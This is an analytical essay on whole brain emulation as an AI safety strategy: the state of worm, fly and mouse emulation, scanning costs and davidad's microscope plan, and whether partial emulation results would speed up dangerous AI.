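|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete | Whole nervous system, sometimes with a simulated body | Specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for two flies | Whole brain, but mostly silenced | Activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Small pieces only | Single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex | Nothing beyond the region |

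Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986 and have since mapped nine more worms, but they lack complete recordings of its neurons at work. The best experiments have captured about half the neurons at once, for a few minutes, in worms that could not move. In crawling worms, experiments have captured under a third, because the head swings nearly twice its own width every second and the body twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow. Schons concludes that the long failure to emulate a worm is weaker evidence against emulating larger brains than critics suppose, since a small animal can be harder to record than a big one.

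Emulation of the fly has gone further. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published a model that uses the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain. They sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron's firing rate depended on the strength of its inputs and whether they excited or inhibited it. The activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and the model cannot fly, learn, socialise or sing. Wiring seems to explain a good deal about a short, fixed action, but it is unknown whether it explains as much about a fly that has learned something.

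Even good recordings may not be enough to set a model's numbers correctly, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, whose activity is

c = w₁ × a + w₂ × b.

If A and B always fire together, so that a and b are equal, recordings reveal only the sum of the two strengths. When the sum is 0.8, the strengths could be 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.5 and −0.7. All three models fit the recordings perfectly, but they predict different activity in C when A fires without B. Researchers can tell them apart by silencing A and watching C, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues want many more experiments that interfere with neurons as well as record them.

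A simulated animal that moves convincingly calls for similar caution. Suppose engineers connect a mapped fly brain to a virtual body and train the link between them until the fly walks. The training might have produced walking with almost any network in place of the brain. The engineers could test this by scrambling the brain's wiring and repeating the training. If the fly still walked, the map would have contributed little, and calling the result an uploaded fly would be misleading.

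The most useful data come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished map in 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues want complete datasets of this kind, plus protein measurements, for the worm, fish and fly, so that researchers can test which details an emulation needs before spending far more on mammals.

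The obstacle to mapping a mouse brain has been human labour. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map would take up to 17 years and cost $200 to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the software that traces neurons through the images. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and correcting a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years. A Google program called PATHFINDER reduces the work about eightyfold, which would still leave 17,500 working years. Another method, from the nonprofit E11 Bio, tags each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can distinguish neighbouring neurons by colour. Schons expects such methods to automate nearly all the correction and reduce the cost of a first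 mouse map to between $100 million and a few hundred million.

Schons is much less hopeful about recording brain activity. Microscopes can now follow up to a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. He estimates that following every neuron in a mouse would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many, and that a human brain would take 17.2 trillion. Researchers therefore hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and proteins determine its behaviour, then apply this to scans of large dead brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

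### A human-sized simulation and a human emulation

In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of human speed, and the GPUs spent most of the run waiting for messages from one another. An upload with Salamon's thousandfold speed-up would have to run 120,000 times faster than this simulation.

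Schons thinks hardware is the lesser problem. He estimates that 20,000 modern GPUs could hold a human-sized network of very simple neurons, although moving data between the GPUs would still slow the network down. The Fudan group simulated the neurons but lacked the information needed to reproduce any particular person's brain.

He expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, his optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He accepts that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The human budget assumes large savings. At today's equipment prices, he estimates the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion.

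Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A laboratory would then have to get to know the emulation from scratch, as it would any other new AI, because there would be no original person whose character and work it already knew.

### Davidad's 600,000 microscopes

The plan that davidad defended in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* aimed at particular people, and at a date before 2040 if funding were unlimited. It relies on expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells. The tissue swells with it, and an ordinary light microscope can then see parts that were too small before. His estimate for one human goes as follows:

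1. The brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Enlarging them elevenfold in each dimension multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A light-sheet microscope, which lights up and photographs one thin layer at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. The whole volume therefore needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or six million years, of microscope time.
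3. To finish in ten years, the project needs about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

This covers only the microscopes. Elsewhere the dialogue mentions 15 years and roughly $500 billion. Even at one microscope per square metre, they would fill a square 780 metres across, though davidad would spread them over ten to a hundred sites.

Mass production should make the microscopes cheaper. A participant in the dialogue supposed that the price falls by a fifth each time the total number built doubles. Building 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, so the last ones would cost 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4 per cent, of the price of the first, and the whole set would cost about $2.4 billion. But this treats $200,000 as the price of the first microscope, when manufacturers have already made some. If they had made a thousand by the time the price reached $200,000, the same rule gives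 about $22 billion for the next 600,000. The true saving depends on how much of the price fall has already happened, and on whether a rule drawn from other industries holds for precision optics.

The cheaper alternative uses X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright beams. X-rays penetrate deeply, so a beamline can image thick pieces of tissue quickly. The picture is too coarse to measure connections between neurons accurately, so technicians would still have to enlarge the brain to 1.9 cubic metres. Current beamlines take about 600 seconds per cubic millimetre. Davidad estimated that if engineers made them ten times faster, the scan would take about 3,000 beamline-years. Three hundred beamlines at $10 million each could finish it in ten years, for $3 billion.

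Without the tenfold improvement, the cost would be about $30 billion. Logan Collins has a far more optimistic estimate of about one year of scanning in total. According to davidad, Collins's coarser images account for about a factor of ten of the difference, and he guessed that the rest comes from combining several improvements that nobody has yet put together.

### What a scan might miss

An X-ray image shows hardly any of the membrane proteins that davidad expected to be an obstacle. The $3 billion plan also works only if researchers can infer the amounts of these proteins from what the image does show, such as the size of each connection and the shape and position of each cell.

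The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed something close to this. He thinks the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that neurons of the same type behave in roughly the same way throughout the brain, and that a neuron's shape reveals its type. Davidad doubts this because two cells of the same type can have learned different things and so have different amounts of protein at their connections. He allows that the size of a connection might carry the same information as the amount of protein.

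To test the assumption that shape predicts protein, researchers would have to measure the proteins, at least in samples from every region of the brain. They can attach a fluorescent tag to one kind of protein and see where it glows, but dozens of kinds may matter, and there are too few colours to tag them all at once. They could photograph a few tags, wash them out and add new ones, if they could repeat this without ruining the tissue. They could also join several dyes into one molecule with its own pattern of colours, like a barcode. If these measurements succeeded and shape did predict protein, researchers would need the slow method only for the samples and could use X-rays for the rest.

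Another participant expected a vaguer problem, in which researchers can scan and simulate but cannot work out why the two disagree. davidad suggested practising on brain organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it is alive, scan it afterwards and see whether a simulation built from the scan produces the same activity. This would test scanning and short-term behaviour well but memory poorly, because an organoid has no life experiences to remember. Researchers could test memory with a trained worm by checking whether its copy still knew where to find food.

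Learning is harder to capture because it is slow. An animal that tastes a new food and feels sick several hours later will avoid that food, so something in its brain must keep a trace of the taste for hours. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would see the same neuron respond differently for no apparent reason. A scan captures a single moment, so it cannot show how the trace forms or fades. Researchers would need separate experiments to learn this, probably for many kinds of cell.

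The history of one small circuit is evidence against a common hope among supporters of uploading, that each part of the brain can be copied without understanding what it is for. In a nursing mother, certain neurons fire together every few minutes and release the hormone that lets down milk. Biologists took decades to build a model of individual cells that produced these pulses, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and everybody knew what the model was supposed to do. Someone copying a circuit without knowing its purpose would also not know when the copy was right.

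If sceptics are right that uploading requires this kind of understanding, it will be more dangerous as well as slower to achieve. People who understood an upload's design could build a version with ten times as much cortex, or replace its ordinary human motives with a desire to raise a company's share price. An upload that nobody understood would be fairly safe to possess, since anyone who altered it would probably break it.

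### What AI developers could take from unfinished work

The main strategic objection to emulation research is that AI developers could use its partial results before anyone completes an upload. A whole brain emulation needs accurate rules for many types of neuron, the wiring, the slow changes behind learning, and the innate drives that make people care about one another. Researchers will probably have good models of some of these parts for years while still not understanding others, and each good model is a partial brain emulation.

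If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns a new concept from a few examples, they would still be far from uploading anyone, because they would lack the person's memories and drives. But an AI company could put the learning method into its own system at once and train that system for whatever it wanted. Companies also have the computers, money and engineers to do this before an emulation project could finish. Salamon raised a similar worry, since emulation and AI research share many inputs.

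Brain recordings, like theories, could help people build powerful AI. In the davidad dialogue, the organiser asked about training a large AI model to predict brain activity instead of text. Thiergart suspected that a model about the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 would be big enough, and that the main obstacle was the shortage of good recordings. She worried that the result would be powerful but not aligned. An emulation project would collect the recordings needed to train such a model.

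How much this matters depends on the chance that the project succeeds in time. Let p be the probability that uploads arrive before dangerous AI, b the amount by which they would then reduce the risk of catastrophe, and h the amount by which the unfinished work raises that risk if they don't. The research reduces risk overall only if

p × b > (1 − p) × h.

Suppose p is 2 per cent and b is 30 percentage points, which makes uploads extremely valuable. The left side is then 0.6 points, so the research does net harm if unfinished work adds more than about 0.61 points of risk. People can therefore agree that uploads would be extremely valuable and still reach opposite conclusions about emulation research, because they differ by a fraction of a percentage point about h or by a few points about p.

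There is little evidence for either number. Neuroscience has contributed few detailed ideas to recent AI, and Schons observes that large language models use quite different architectures from the brain's. This could mean that the brain's methods have little to offer AI developers. But nobody has yet produced a partial emulation good enough to be worth copying, so the record is also consistent with the danger being real and still ahead.

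### Mapping without modelling

Some people who fear partial emulations still want scientists to map whole brains. They argue that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a complete map would add little to it. If the cortex uses roughly one learning algorithm throughout, biologists have already learned much of what a map could show about it from decades of studying small pieces. One project has recorded and imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A map also captures only a single moment, so it may contain what an animal has learned without showing the learning process. Current AI systems are already good at storing what people know.

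On this view, a whole-brain map would mostly add information about innate drives such as compassion. AI developers have little use for these, but alignment researchers might learn how to build similar drives into an AI.

This is a good argument for mapping, but if the cortex varies more than the theory implies, a complete map could reveal useful designs that small samples missed. The argument also gives little support to uploading, because a map cannot run by itself. A laboratory that wants an upload has to add the learning rules, which are the dangerous part according to the argument. So someone can consistently support a mapping project and oppose the emulation project that would use its results.

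### Keeping the work secret

An emulation project is unlikely to keep all its work secret until the first upload runs, because so many people would be involved. The scenario in the dialogue has up to a hundred sites and needs about 100,000 technicians. Even a far smaller project would have trouble preventing leaks. If 500 people work for 20 years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of revealing something important, the expected number of leaks is ten and the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If each person were ten times more careful, the chance of no leak would still be only 37 per cent.

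Not every employee would know something dangerous, and a project could divide the knowledge so that few people understood the whole. But dividing it would make it harder for people to compare scans, recordings and simulations and notice what is wrong, which emulation depends on. The field is also currently open. Zanichelli and colleagues published their data for anyone to use, and most people with the necessary skills work in universities that reward publication.

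In practice, a project to copy brains would learn things that others could use. A sufficiently fine scanner could in principle let it copy a whole brain without studying the parts, but it would still have to test its methods on organoids, worms and mice, and fit models of neurons to the results. Those tests would be partial emulations. Any machine able to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, probably some time earlier.

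### Whether fast AI progress makes the harm small

One worry listed among the unanswered questions at the end of the dialogue is that work towards uploads would also advance brain-like AI, though short timelines may have made this worry moot, according to the same list. If companies are about to build dangerous AI with their present methods, a few hints from neuroscience will hardly change when they build it.

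This lowers h, but it also lowers p. If dangerous AI is five years away, partial emulations have little time to do harm and uploads have almost no chance of arriving. Suppose that, in the earlier example, fast progress reduces the harm from 1 point to 0.1 and the chance of success from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The benefit falls to 0.03 points while the harm is still about 0.1, so the research still does more harm than good on balance, though by less.

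Supporters could point out that uploads are worth having only if brains can still do something important that AI cannot. But this also helps the opponents' case, because researchers would have to reproduce that ability in a computer by the time they made the upload, and other people could try to extract it.

### Which is likely to come first

Forecasts of when AI will do most of what human researchers do range from the next few years to about the middle of the century. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, which would come before such AI only if the slowest of these forecasts were right. His longest delay would push that date to the end of the 2090s. His estimate is for a generic human, and copying a particular alignment researcher, with her memories and way of learning, would presumably take longer.

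Davidad's target of 2040 fits better, but he assumed nearly unlimited money from the start. If his 15-year timeline began in 2027, it would end in 2042. Money can buy more microscopes, but nobody can say how long it will take to learn how to measure the proteins, or to discover what a first attempt left out.

AI could shorten the work, and in the dialogue davidad ordered the tasks by how soon it could help. Tracing neurons in images came first, and AI had begun to speed that up by 2017. Modelling the brain's activity and directing microscopes more efficiently came next, followed by engineering the equipment. Managing and repairing a vast fleet of machines came last, and he thought it would require something close to superintelligence. The participants also doubted that AI could soon work out what a failed simulation was missing.

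Schons agrees that AI will help greatly in places, but he does not expect the gains to multiply. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If five years of a 20-year project went to growing cells, preparing brains and waiting for results, the project would still take five years even if an AI did everything else instantly. Better planning would shorten that somewhat. But a scan destroys the brain, so a careful laboratory would want to emulate at least one mouse successfully before it scanned a volunteer, and every failed attempt would take months.

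An AI that could bring uploading forward by decades would also be close to the AI that uploads were supposed to make safe. People would have to trust it to build the uploads that would then check whether such systems can be trusted. They could reduce the risk by using it only for tasks they can verify, such as tracing neurons, and by testing each brain model against recordings that weren't used to build it. But today's AI can already speed up those tasks, and the remaining problems would still take people a long time.

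### Emulation during a pause

The best prospect for uploads may be an agreement to stop making AI more capable. Researchers could keep using the AI they already had, and uploads would have time to arrive. If uploads needed 20 more years of work and the agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting long enough. If researchers had already done five years of that work when the agreement began, the chance would rise to about 46 per cent. If existing AI could help them finish in two years, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

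This supports Will Aldred's argument for starting early, and it favours work that takes a long time but tells AI developers little, such as better microscopes, methods for preserving tissue and maps of whole brains. Research on the brain's learning rules could tell them more, and a government can watch large data centres much more easily than people thinking about how neurons learn. If an emulation project discovered a learning method that worked well on ordinary computers, and someone published it, inspectors might no longer be able to tell who was building dangerous AI. Unfinished work could then do more additional harm during a pause than before it, when companies were advancing quickly anyway. A government that wanted uploads would have to license and inspect the last part of the research as it does AI development, even though the project was meant to make AI safe.
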